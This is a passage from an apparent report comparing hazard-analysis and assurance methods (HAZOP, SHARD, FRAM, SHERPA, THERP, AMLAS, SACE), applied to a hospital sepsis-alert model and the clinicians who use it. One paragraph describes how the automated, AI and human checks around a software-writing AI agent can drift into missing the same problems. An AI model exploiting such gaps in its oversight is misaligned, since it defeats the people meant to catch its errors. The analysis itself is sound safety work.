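| Project | Message deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Hazards found in the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot with an arm (PHRIENDS) | 1,397 | 589 | 21 |
| Robotic walker (MIRAS) | 676 | 163 | 16 |
| Factory co-worker robot (SAPHARI) | 2,196 | 87 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. For the walker, the HAZOP-UML analysis covered every hazard from an earlier workshop and added others, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is encouraging, although Guiochet's own laboratory trained the analysts and reviewed their work. The share of deviations that the analysts could interpret ranged from 4% to 42%, even though Guiochet describes the three systems as similarly complex. The analyst with the lowest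 share reported the most hazards. A long table therefore doesn't show that an analysis was thorough, and some of the variation may come from how each analyst understood the guide words.

HAZOP-UML also lets a single analyst carry out most of the study, with experts checking the diagrams beforehand and the results afterwards. This saves time, but a nurse who only checks a finished diagram has fewer chances to mention that night staff silence the alerts. NHS Digital warns that a team is unlikely to identify hazards correctly if it consults only engineers and safety specialists. LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory where Guiochet developed the method, no longer supports the software for it but says that the method has passed into industry.

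Analysts can also apply SHARD directly to a human judgement. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a prototype robot whose arms support patients with limited upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Radiographers cannot hold these patients because of the radiation. One node in the analysis is the question "Patient OK?". Under omission, nobody checks on the patient. Under commission, the radiographer misreads the signs, or is in a hurry, and marks a patient in distress as fine. The team proposes requiring the patient's explicit agreement. Under "value", the team's name for "incorrect", it considers a badly set threshold for the patient's wellbeing, which could cause alarm fatigue or let problems go unnoticed.

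The guide words apply less well to judgements than to data. Stefanakos and colleagues found that "early" and "late" often add nothing for a purely logical decision, because a premature decision shows up as a wrong one. They kept both words for "Patient OK?", where a radiographer might record the answer before the patient has had time to respond.

Stefanakos and colleagues left most errors by patients and radiographers to a separate STPA, which covered over-trust in the automation and misread status indicators. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) had similarly used SHARD for the robot's operation and STPA for the user's actions. Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that the two methods together revealed hazards that either alone would probably have missed. But because they assigned most human errors to STPA in advance, their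 results cannot show how many of those errors SHARD would have found.

X-HAZOP, which Menon, Rainer and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of harms. According to Stefanakos and colleagues, it uses scenarios and involves the people affected to find ethical hazards in assistive robots, including bias, marginalisation and threats to autonomy and dignity. Analysts who applied it to the sepsis alert might find that the model serves some groups of patients worse than others, but explaining why a doctor misreads a score is a different task.

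### When the AI stays at the centre

Other adaptations refine the guide words for the AI but give the person little attention. Molloy and McDermid adapt them for the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, which use cameras and other sensors to build a picture of the surroundings. "No" means that the system misses a relevant object, "as well as" means that it detects one that isn't there, and "other than" means that it misclassifies one, as when a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. They add "intermittent" because of accidents such as the one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software kept reclassifying her, discarded her previous path each time, and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact.

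These guide words would improve the analysis of the sepsis model. "Intermittent", for instance, suggests a score that keeps crossing the alert threshold. But Molloy and McDermid apply the words at the point where the perception software passes its output to the decision software, which has to accept that output because it has nothing to check it against. On the ward, a doctor makes the decision and can examine the patient. An analysis that stopped where the score reaches the doctor would leave out both the doctor's chance to catch the model's error and the doctor's own errors.

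Molloy and McDermid recognise that people struggle to supervise such systems, since drivers may not know whether or why a component is failing, and a software update can change a car's behaviour overnight. A retrained sepsis model could surprise doctors in the same way. But the parameters in the tables are quantities such as distance and lane position, or the car's own braking and warnings, and the driver appears mainly among the effects. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) uses a similarly narrow example, the perception component of an underwater robot that docks itself.

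### Barriers and bow-ties

Bow-tie analysis gives people a more prominent place, as defences. Analysts draw a diagram shaped like a bow tie, with a hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The lines from the causes carry barriers that could prevent the hazard, and the lines to the consequences carry barriers that could limit the harm.

SMART, the NHS toolset, combines bow-ties with process diagrams of the steps in a clinical task. On the sepsis ward, the diagram would run from taking the patient's measurements to giving antibiotics. Analysts can look for hazards at each step, including those that involve no software. The hazard in the middle of the bow-tie might be that a patient with developing sepsis goes untreated. One cause is a low score from the model, and a barrier against it is the nurse examining patients on regular rounds. If the hazard occurs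 anyway, an emergency team may prevent the patient's death.

The barrier "clinician checks the output" depends on the clinician having time to check, understanding what the output means, having evidence that does not come from the model, and being free to overrule it. Analysts will be tempted to add this barrier wherever the model could be wrong, without checking those conditions. The doctor who mistook 18% for the risk without treatment did check the output, but the patient still went untreated.

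It also matters whether the barrier fails independently of the model. Suppose 100 patients are developing sepsis, the model misses 40 of them, and nurses on their rounds normally notice 80% of sepsis cases. If the nurses do as well with the patients the model missed, 8 go unnoticed:

40 × (1 − 0.80) = 8

However, the model may have missed these patients because their temperature and blood pressure looked normal, which would mislead a nurse too. The absence of an alert may also have reassured the nurse. If nurses notice only half of these patients, the number rises to 20:

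40 × (1 − 0.50) = 20

The bow-tie looks the same in both cases, and it would still look the same a year later even if nurses had come to rely on the alert and made fewer rounds. Another mistake is to count one person as several barriers. If the same doctor checks the score, reviews the laboratory results and leads the emergency response, the diagram shows three barriers, but all three could fail on one very busy night.

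Requiring people to show that they are paying attention may not help much. Molloy and McDermid describe a driver who sat in the back of a Peugeot and boasted that a water bottle was driving. The bottle put enough force on the steering wheel to imitate a driver's hands, and the car left the motorway. Similarly, a hospital that makes doctors click "reviewed" beside every score will have a complete record of reviews even if the doctors haven't thought about the patients.

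Designers can sometimes rely less on a person's check. In the mammography project, Stefanakos and colleagues require the X-ray to stay locked until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. This works because the danger is acting too soon. A lock would not help with untreated sepsis, where the danger is that nobody acts, because it cannot make a doctor examine the patient.

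### Is "moderate" fair?

Hagiwara and colleagues' "moderate" rating seems too high for HAZOP and SHARD in their standard forms. The guide words prompt a team to consider a missing or late alert, but the team can complete every row for the software without asking what a doctor thinks the score means. STPA requires a team to ask that question once the doctor is in the diagram, whereas a SHARD team must first think to make interpretation a node.

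Once the team does so, the gap narrows. The "Patient OK?" node shows that SHARD can cover a human judgement in some detail, and HAZOP-UML has a place for false assumptions. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues group HAZOP with STPA as methods that address human error only indirectly. "Moderate" is therefore fair for how an adapted HAZOP covers decisions and interpretation. It is too high for feedback over months, because a table of deviations shows neither the loop from treatment to retraining nor how fast the scores would fall.

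SMART gets its rating for a different reason. Its process diagrams show the clinician's task, which a diagram of data flows would leave out, but a bow-tie on its own does not explain why a clinician's check might fail. A hospital that uses SMART could address this with little extra work by applying SHARD's five guide words to every barrier that depends on a person. For the barrier "nurse examines the patient on regular rounds", the first guide word is omission, so the team would have to ask whether nurses still make those rounds when the screen shows no alert.

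## FRAM, SHERPA and error probabilities: methods that start from human work

A hospital's procedures may require nurses to measure every patient's temperature and blood pressure every four hours. On a busy night, nurses see the sickest patients first and reach some of the others late. Safety researchers call the procedure work-as-imagined and what the nurses actually do work-as-done. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, a study of wound care, warns that developers often design for the work described in textbooks and policies. To learn whether nurses still make their rounds when the screen shows no alert, a hospital has to study work-as-done.

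### Functions and their six aspects

FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, gives analysts a way to describe it. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a guide by the method's inventor, breaks work down into functions. A function is an activity that produces a result, such as "to diagnose a patient", and a person, a machine or an organisation can carry it out. Analysts describe each function by up to six aspects. They might describe three functions of the sepsis alert like this:

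| Aspect | To record measurements (nurse) | To score the patient (model) | To interpret the alert (nurse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: what starts the function | A round is due | New measurements in the record | An alert on the screen |
| Output: what it produces | Measurements in the record | A score, and an alert if the score is high | A decision about how soon to examine the patient |
| Precondition: what must be true first | The patient is on the ward | The record has enough data | The nurse is at a screen |
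| Resource: what it needs or uses up | Thermometer, nurse's time | The trained model | Nurse's time, memory of the patient |
| Control: what regulates it | Schedule of rounds | Alert threshold | Hospital policy on alerts |
| Time: what limits its timing | Every four hours | Within a minute of new data | Before the next urgent task |

A link between two functions appears wherever the output of one is also an aspect of the other, as the alert is here. Analysts don't draw the links themselves. If a function depends on something, another function must produce it. Hollnagel teaches this rule with the example of making instant noodles. The cook waits two to three minutes, but neither pouring the water nor closing the lid produces the waiting time, so the analyst has to add another function, reading the instructions. By the same rule, the trained model in the table needs a function that produces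 it. Adding that function brings the developers into the analysis, whereas an STPA team can leave them outside its diagram.

Hollnagel lets the analyst stop at background functions, which need only an output and are assumed to stay constant during the activity being studied. An analyst studying one night's work would naturally treat retraining as a background function, and so may never ask how the ward's records change the next model. Hollnagel says a background function belongs in the foreground if it can vary and affect other functions, but to follow this advice, the analyst must first choose to study months of work instead of one night.

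### A busy night without an error

Analysts next describe how each function's output varies. It can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. By default, Hollnagel assumes that people's performance varies often and widely and that technology is stable. There is usually reason to doubt that an AI model is stable. The sepsis score depends on how complete and recent the measurements are, and retraining can change what a given score means.

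On a quiet night, the nurse enters a patient's measurements at the bedside. The alert appears while the nurse is still nearby. The nurse reads the explanation, looks at the patient again and calls the doctor.

On a busy night, the nurse writes down the measurements of eight patients and enters them all later at the desk, which saves time. The model scores the measurements correctly, but some are an hour old, and four alerts appear at once. Knowing that most alerts are false, the nurse starts with the highest score and skips the explanations. The third alert is for a patient who looked well an hour ago. The nurse assumes it is out of date and leaves it for later. On the quiet night, the same score would have sent the nurse back to the bedside. If the patient has worsened in the meantime, treatment starts late.

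Nobody has made an error, since entering the measurements together and starting with the highest score were both sensible. Hollnagel calls the result functional resonance: variations too small to matter separately combine into one that does. Variations can also dampen each other. If a colleague happens to pass the patient's bed and notices the change, the late alert does no harm. Analysts look for dampening too, because in Hollnagel's view work goes well and goes badly for much the same reasons.

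Research on real wards suggests the example is realistic. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* cites Schutijser and colleagues, who found that time pressure and interruptions contributed to staff skipping or rushing medication double-checks.

In *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management*, McNab, Freestone and colleagues (2018) used FRAM to study how patients with possible sepsis reach hospital in one part of Scotland. The process did not involve AI. From 15 interviews and a sample of records, the team identified 14 functions, all with variable outputs. GPs thought their receptionists were good at spotting seriously ill patients, but a receptionist doubted that they would recognise sepsis. One GP decided to admit a man on sight, took his temperature and pulse, and skipped the other measurements.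 This saved time, but hospital staff use those measurements to assess patients.

Out of hours, only 10 of 29 patients with suspected sepsis had a full set of measurements. McNab and colleagues report a full set for 32 of 50 patients with any suspected infection, but that figure must be slightly wrong, because they also report that only 31 of the 50 had a recorded breathing rate, which is part of the set. The GP's shortcut would still matter to a hospital that planned to run a sepsis model on such records, because the model could have incomplete data for some of the patients whose doctors were most worried.

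### What FRAM adds to a control diagram, and what it lacks

A good STPA team could write the busy night as a loss scenario with late feedback, but it would start from an unsafe control action and work back to its causes. A FRAM analyst starts by asking nurses how they get through an ordinary night, and so may hear about the handwritten notes before anyone suspects that they matter. FRAM can also represent links that are neither control nor feedback, such as the link between recording measurements and interpreting alerts, which both take up the same nurse's time.

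A control diagram is better than FRAM at showing who can overrule the model and what each person thinks is happening. None of FRAM's six aspects is a belief, but Hollnagel does count an output as imprecise if it misleads the function that receives it. The retrained score of 18% is imprecise in this sense for a doctor who needs to know the risk without treatment. This describes the problem well, but an analyst who had not already heard about the misreading would have no particular reason to record this imprecision.

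The two methods also differ in how they handle feedback during use. In FRAM, a patient's response to treatment can be the output of one function and the input to the next decision, so the analyst can trace feedback that exists. Missing feedback is harder to spot, because there is no output to record. STPA analysts use each person's responsibilities to work out what feedback that person needs, which exposes the gaps. McNab and colleagues did learn that staff rarely got the feedback they wanted on their own decisions, but this came from interviews with the staff.

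Slater (2025), in *The Full Set*, recommends combining the methods, using STPA for control and FRAM for how people adapt. The advice is reasonable, but Slater doesn't test it, and combining the methods could take considerable extra work. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* notes that FRAM models can become too complex for clinicians to read easily. McNab and colleagues simplified theirs before discussing it with local staff. One function they left out was managing staff capacity, because they thought their project was unlikely to influence it. But their interviews showed that staff spent less time judging a case's urgency when the practice was busy.

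### SHERPA: errors step by step

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, covers the steps of a single task in more detail than FRAM does. Researchers have used the two methods together in intensive care. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber explain the thinking behind SHERPA with an example from the 1940s. Pilots who had just landed often retracted the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. Chapanis investigated and found that the two switches were identical and side by side. Anyone who had listed the pilot's steps and looked at the switches could have predicted the mistake.

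In SHERPA, analysts first break the task into goals and steps. They classify each step as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication. Each type has its own list of possible errors, and someone who knows the work picks out the credible ones. The version in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* lists 24 errors, including performing the right action on the wrong object. For each credible error, analysts record the consequence, whether a later step allows recovery, a rough likelihood, how critical it is and a possible remedy.

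The two entries below for the sepsis alert also record the conditions that make each error more likely, which Stanton and Baber's procedure does not list separately. Without these conditions, the analysis would omit the busy night.

| | Nurse reads the alert | Doctor checks laboratory results before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Type of step | Retrieval | Check |
| Error | Incomplete: nurse reads the score but not the age of the measurements | Omitted: doctor decides from the score alone |
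| Consequence | Nurse takes an old score for a current one and examines the patient late | Doctor overlooks results that contradict the score |
| Recovery | Next round of measurements | Colleague reviews the decision at handover |
| Conditions that make it likelier | Several alerts at once; age shown on another screen | Heavy workload; recent scores have been right |
| Likelihood | High | Medium |
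| Critical | Yes | Yes |
| Remedy | Show the age beside the score | Show the results beside the score |

SHERPA's main strength is that its entries are specific enough for a designer to act on. It is weaker on interpretation. Its three retrieval errors are getting no information, the wrong information or only part of it. The doctor who mistakes 18% for the risk without treatment fits none of these, because he or she has the complete, correct number but misunderstands what it means. Embrey's original 1986 version also named the psychological mechanism behind each error, which might have led an analyst to ask about misunderstanding, but later versions dropped this.

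If the task is "respond to an alert", there are no steps to analyse when no alert appears, so the analyst has to examine the nurse's routine rounds as a separate task. The method covers feedback during use under recovery, since a later measurement can reveal an earlier mistake, but it doesn't cover feedback over time. If an analyst rates the omitted check "medium" in the alert's first month, nothing in the method prompts them to review that rating a year later, when doctors may trust the score more. Stanton and Baber also acknowledge that methods of this kind depend heavily on the analyst's judgment, and that two analysts may predict different errors for the same task.

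### Giving errors a probability

Human reliability analysis uses numbers instead of ratings such as "medium", which a hospital can't use to calculate how many patients will go untreated. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for Britain's workplace safety regulator, Bell and Holroyd (2009) found 72 tools and acronyms in the field and judged 17 tools potentially useful for major industrial hazards. One of these is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann described in a handbook for the nuclear industry.

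THERP analysts break a task into parts and look up a basic error probability for each. They adjust these probabilities for conditions such as stress or poor equipment, and then for dependence, meaning the effect of one failure on the chance of the next. They combine the results in a tree whose branches represent success and failure. The tree can include recovery, such as a later blood test that exposes a missed case. But a doctor's misunderstanding of the score appears only as part of an error probability, with no explanation of how it arose.

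Bell and Holroyd report that an independent test of THERP and two other methods found all three reasonably accurate. They also report that early methods like THERP are often criticised for neglecting context, organisational factors and errors of commission. The last is a serious gap for the sepsis alert, because acting on a false alarm is an error of commission. Slater adds that these methods treat people mainly as sources of error. An analyst using them could easily leave out the passing colleague who notices a deteriorating patient.

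### When the person and the AI miss the same cases

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses error probabilities to defend imperfect AI. The paper responds to a test of AI models on laboratory safety, whose developers concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy partly because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that laboratories already have people looking for hazards. If a person misses 20% and the AI misses 30%, both miss only 6%:

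0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

Together, the person and the AI therefore catch 94% of hazards, compared with 80% for the person alone. Radpour argues that an AI model doesn't get tired or become used to dangerous shortcuts, so it can catch what people overlook. For a tired person on a night shift who misses half of all hazards, the same AI would reduce the share missed to 15%.

These figures assume that people act on every correct warning and that errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to miss a hazard that the AI has missed than any other. If the person ignores half of the correct warnings about hazards they had overlooked, the pair misses 13% instead of 6%. Radpour treats false alarms mainly as a nuisance, but they also make people more likely to ignore correct warnings. Radpour recognises that people may ignore warnings or defer to wrong outputs, and calls correlated errors the most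 dangerous case. But the paper also maintains that errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises, and its table of results does not account for dependence.

Automation bias and shared evidence are both reasons to expect dependence. For example, the normal measurements could mislead both the model and the nurses on their rounds. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls independence an idealised assumption that may not hold in many real deployments. It corresponds to a setting where the person and the AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer, but staff on the ward see the model's answer first.

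THERP's dependence formulas convert the probability that staff miss a case when they work alone, here 20%, into the probability that they miss a case the model has already missed. Multiplying this by the model's 30% miss rate gives the share of cases that both miss.

| Dependence | Formula | Staff miss, of the cases the model missed | Both miss, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 20% | 6% |
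| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 24% | 7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 31% | 9% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 60% | 18% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

Staff working alone would miss 20 of every 100 patients with developing sepsis. With the alert, they would miss 6 if their errors were independent of the model's, but 18 under high dependence. If staff miss more than two thirds of the patients the model missed, they do worse with the alert than without it.

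Dependence reduces the benefit of the AI check less in Radpour's night-shift example. Even at high dependence, a person who would miss half of all hazards alone misses about 23% with the AI, if they act on its correct warnings. The case for an AI check is therefore strongest where people perform badly, though tired people may also be the most likely to rely on it.

### Choosing a level of dependence

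An early edition of the THERP handbook, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls zero dependence "most unusual" when one person checks another's work. It advises analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and place, and to choose the higher level if in doubt. In one example, about a tax return, someone who checks a column of figures by adding it from top to bottom again is likely to repeat the original mistake, while adding from the bottom up gives a more independent check. Similarly, a doctor on the ward who examines the patient makes a more independent check than one who rereads the measurements behind the score.

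The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the handbook's formulas describe successive human actions and applying them to a model and a nurse is an analogy. The results also depend on the order of the tasks. If staff judge the patient first and the model second, the same formulas give 8% at moderate dependence and 13% at high dependence. This difference comes from the arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that this order is safer.

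Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that THERP's dependence levels never had a documented technical basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Low, moderate and high dependence are set at 5%, 14% and 50% of the way from independence to certain failure. Yang and Park estimated dependence for eight pairs of actions by students operating a simulated nuclear plant, and got values from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, so the evidence for any particular value is weak, but the range suggests that a single level won't suit every pair of tasks.

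The NRC's newer guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, has analysts consider how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. This fits the sepsis alert better than choosing a level from a list. When the model misses a patient, the nurse sees no alert on the screen, may feel reassured and may visit other patients first. The analyst can then ask what the hospital could change about each of these.

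Adding more checks may not solve the problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses FRAM to model an AI agent that writes software, with automated tests, AI review and human review between the agent and the finished product. It describes how these checks can drift from catching each other's misses to all missing the same problems. Vague instructions, gaps in monitoring and automation bias can together cause this drift, although each is unremarkable by itself.

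Clinicians can also become less likely to correct an AI's errors when it is much more accurate than they are. Campagner and colleagues found this effect, which they call a "dominance trap", in an analysis of seven clinical case studies. They also found that a clinician and an AI together could still outperform either alone despite automation bias, as long as the two tended to make different mistakes. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its staff catch the cases the model misses, as well as how accurate the staff and the model are separately.

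It can estimate this from its own records. Suppose the model missed 30 patients with developing sepsis, and staff missed 18 of them. If staff working alone would miss 20%, they should have missed only 6 of the 30. By Yang and Park's formula, the degree of dependence is the excess over those 6, divided by the largest excess possible:

(18 − 6) / (30 − 6) = 0.50

This is THERP's high level. But the 20% has to be measured among staff who worked without the alert, either before the hospital installed it or in a hold-out group. A figure from before installation will become less reliable with time. If nurses get less practice at spotting sepsis because the alert usually does it for them, they will miss more than 20% on their own, and data on patients whose nurses could see the alert will not show the hospital this change.

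## AMLAS and other assurance frameworks: where the person enters the argument

A hospital that knows how often its staff catch the cases the model misses still has to decide whether the alert is safe enough to use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind such a decision so that other people can challenge it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, the usual way of drawing an assurance case. The diagram has a claim at the top, such as "the sepsis alert is acceptably safe on this ward". The team states a strategy for splitting the claim into smaller ones and keeps splitting until it can support each one with evidence, such as a test result.

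The diagram also records context and assumptions. The context might be adult wards with a laboratory that is open all night, and one assumption might be that nurses take measurements every four hours. The argument holds only while the context and assumptions remain true. If the hospital moved the alert to a children's ward, then even with the same evidence, the safety case would no longer apply.

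A team can use good evidence to support the wrong claim, such as offering a test of the model's accuracy as proof that patients will receive treatment in time. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists criticisms of safety cases, including a lack of guidance on building effective arguments, poor treatment of uncertainty and a tendency towards confirmation bias. Confirmation bias is a particular danger when the argument relies on people. A team that sets out to show that doctors check the scores will find some who do, and may not look for nights when nobody checked them.

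### The six stages of AMLAS

Developers work through *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) while they build the machine-learning component. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York maintains the guidance, and the example uses on its AMLAS web page include a wildfire-detecting satellite and the AI Clinician, a system for sepsis treatment.

| Stage | What the team does | Where a person can appear |
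|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the model must meet | As a safeguard against the model's errors |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for the model | In the error rates the team accepts, and in any requirement that users can interpret the output |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | As the source of labels and of the decisions in the records |
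| 4. Learning | Trains and compares models | Mainly as a developer |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model on data it has not seen | Mainly as a tester |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model, tests it in realistic scenarios and plans monitoring | As a user who can override the model |

The first two stages matter most for the doctor. Hawkins and colleagues advise the team to consider human oversight, and problems such as automation bias, when it decides what to demand of the model. Suppose the hospital will accept that the model and the staff together miss at most 6% of sepsis cases. If staff miss 20% of the cases the model missed, the model may miss up to 30% of all cases:

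0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30

At THERP's high level of dependence, staff miss 60% of those cases, and the model may miss only 10%:

0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10

An optimistic belief about doctors therefore lowers the standard for the model. Testing the model later will not expose the mistake, because the test will use the same lowered standard.

The team must always set requirements for performance and for robustness, which is the model's ability to cope with inputs somewhat unlike its training data. Hawkins and colleagues treat interpretability as an optional "soft constraint" and want a clear link to safety before a team makes it a safety requirement. The sepsis alert has such a link, since a doctor who mistakes an 18% score for the risk without treatment may wait until morning. The team could require the screen to make clear which risk the score describes, but it would think of this only if somebody had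 already found the misreading.

In the data stage, the team checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Records from the alert's first year could pass all four checks and still produce the misleading 18%. The team might even judge them more relevant than older records, because they match the ward where the model will run. The closest warning in the guidance is that predictions of death among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand. A team that saw the parallel would require the records to show who received treatment.

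People also supply the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled the correct labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. Diagnoses of sepsis are judgements too, so the team needs to know how the doctors reached them.

In the deployment stage, the team predicts the model's errors and shows that the wider system stays safe when they occur. One example in the guidance is a six-month hospital trial of a retinal diagnosis system, in which clinicians make the decisions and can override the output. Hawkins and colleagues present the trial as a way for clinicians to evaluate the system. A hospital could also use it to evaluate how well clinicians' overrides work as a safeguard, by counting how often they overrode wrong outputs and how often they overrode correct ones.

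After deployment, the system must monitor the model's outputs and internal states, and somebody must check that the key assumptions still hold. Checking the assumptions can help detect growing reliance on the alert. The model's outputs will not show that nurses have stopped their regular rounds, but the hospital must check for this if the team recorded "nurses examine every patient on regular rounds" as an assumption. The developers must also repeat the deployment stage for every updated model, so they can ask again what the scores mean after each retraining.

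### SACE and the "minimal" rating

Hagiwara and colleagues rated AMLAS "minimal" for how explicitly it models human-AI interaction. This is close to right for what the guidance requires, since a team could meet every requirement in the stages on scoping, safety requirements and deployment and write very little about the doctor. Hawkins and colleagues mark requirements with the word "shall" and use notes and examples only for clarification. In these stages, the passages on automation bias, clinicians' checks and overrides are all notes or examples. The main exception is the definition of a test scenario, which includes interaction with users.

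The reason given for the rating, that interpretability is a property AMLAS concentrates on, is less accurate. The citation is also wrong, because NHS Digital credits Hawkins and colleagues. The survey by Ashmore and colleagues is only one of the guidance's references, though Ashmore commented on a draft.

A more basic difficulty with the comparison is that HAZOP and STPA help a team find hazards, whereas AMLAS starts from the results of a hazard analysis. Its argument rests on the explicit assumption that the safety requirements assigned to the model are correct, which has to be justified in the safety case for the whole system. If the AMLAS part of a safety case hardly mentions the doctor, another team may already have analysed the doctor's role, or nobody may have.

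York researchers have written a companion process to AMLAS for the whole system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) updates the version first issued in 2022. Its eight stages run from defining where the system will operate to verifying that it is safe, and it leaves machine-learning components to AMLAS. The team must define what the system can do autonomously, but according to a note, people may share responsibility for these tasks, for instance by monitoring the system and intervening. One example safety requirement is that the alarms of an autonomous insulin pump must not needlessly distract intensive-care nurses.

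SACE also has a method for analysing decisions, in which the team tabulates what is true, what the system believes and what the system could do, then looks for dangerous combinations. In one example, an object is in a robot's path, but the robot believes the path is clear and continues at the same speed. The same table would work for the doctor. One dangerous combination would be that the patient is developing sepsis, but the doctor believes otherwise and waits.

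However, the SACE procedure applies to the autonomous system's decisions. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues treat classifying a patient's vital signs as understanding and changing the patient's medication as deciding. With the sepsis alert, the model does the classifying, but the doctor decides on treatment. A team that followed the procedure literally would analyse whether the model should send an alert, and might never analyse the doctor's decision about antibiotics. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* gives a clinical support tool as an example of an autonomous system, so York evidently means SACE to cover such tools, but a hospital would still have to extend the analysis to the doctor.

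SACE covers human problems most fully when it discusses handing control back to a person. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people monitor automation poorly, lose skills they seldom use, and may misunderstand a system that is behaving safely and override it. They cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. A similar problem would arise on the ward if the network failed at night and nurses who had relied on the alert for a year had to spot sepsis without it.

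Hawkins and colleagues suggest HAZOP, STPA or FRAM for conditions outside the system's intended range, so a team can use the methods from the earlier sections directly in the argument. They also propose a HAZOP guide word for information, "erroneous but credible". It would suit a score based on hour-old measurements, and in applying it the team has to consider who would believe the score and why.

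Together, AMLAS and SACE deserve a higher rating than "minimal" for oversight and handover, though the warnings about handover are again in a note. They are still weak on feedback over time. The top claim in a SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but the guidance covers only what the team does before deployment.

### Versions for healthcare

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, held workshops on AMLAS with two makers of healthcare AI. One company's model acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other's identifies patients likely to need unplanned care. Both companies judged safety mostly by performance figures, and neither explicitly derived the model's safety requirements from those of the wider system. The mammogram company argued that a more accurate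 model was safer, but added that safety also depended on how a hospital introduced it. Two companies are a very small sample. Employees of both helped write the review, but they had little reason to exaggerate this gap in their own practice.

Laher and colleagues recommended guidance on where clinicians should take part. NHS Digital's supplement to AMLAS, last edited in February 2023, provides this for the scoping, safety requirements, data and deployment stages. Clinicians can describe how patients move through care, say what explanations they need, and help write the test scenarios. Under the supplement, manufacturers should also consider safety requirements for automation bias, situational awareness and the way people and machines work together. This goes well beyond what AMLAS itself requires.

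NHS Digital suggests six techniques for finding the hazards, including HAZOP, SHARD and FRAM. The list, which NHS Digital says is incomplete, does not include STPA, the technique that most directly examines what a doctor believes.

In the supplement, NHS Digital also asks for a safety requirement on data drift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. NHS Digital attributes drift to diverse populations and changing diseases. It warns manufacturers not to assume that a hospital's historic records are free of bias, but does not mention that an alert can change the data by prompting treatment. More usefully for the sepsis alert, it tells the manufacturer and the hospital to agree who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it. This makes it harder for the hospital to treat retraining as the manufacturer's responsibility alone.

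Two NHS standards already require a clinical safety case. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), the standards require a log of hazards and controls, a safety case showing that the remaining risks are acceptable, and monitoring after deployment. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, argues that they assume predictable software and do not define what evidence about an AI model's reasoning should look like.

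Gigiu proposes adding such evidence during hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring. The worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system. An analysis using SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a score, shows that the model relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The team logs the risk that the model will miss unusual cases, retrains it and checks the explanations again. Clinicians then review examples to see whether the model's reasoning makes sense.

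This could uncover a real fault in the model, but most of the evidence is about the model, and only the clinical evaluation tests whether staff understand its output. Monitoring changes in the explanations could also miss the drop from 30% to 18%. If treatment lowered the recorded risk by a similar proportion for all patients, every score could fall while the same measurements remained the most important. Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tried the proposal in a live NHS setting and that SHAP's results can vary with how analysts sample the data. The paper recommends using explanations to support other safety tests, not to replace them.

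Aftab's York doctoral thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (2025), develops a method for finding hazards and building a safety case for software that talks to patients, and applies it to an agent in use in NHS hospitals. Its list of possible failures includes causes that lie with the user and the surroundings. The SHARD analysis covers both the patient's call and the input of a human supervisor, and so treats the supervisor as a part of the system that can go wrong.

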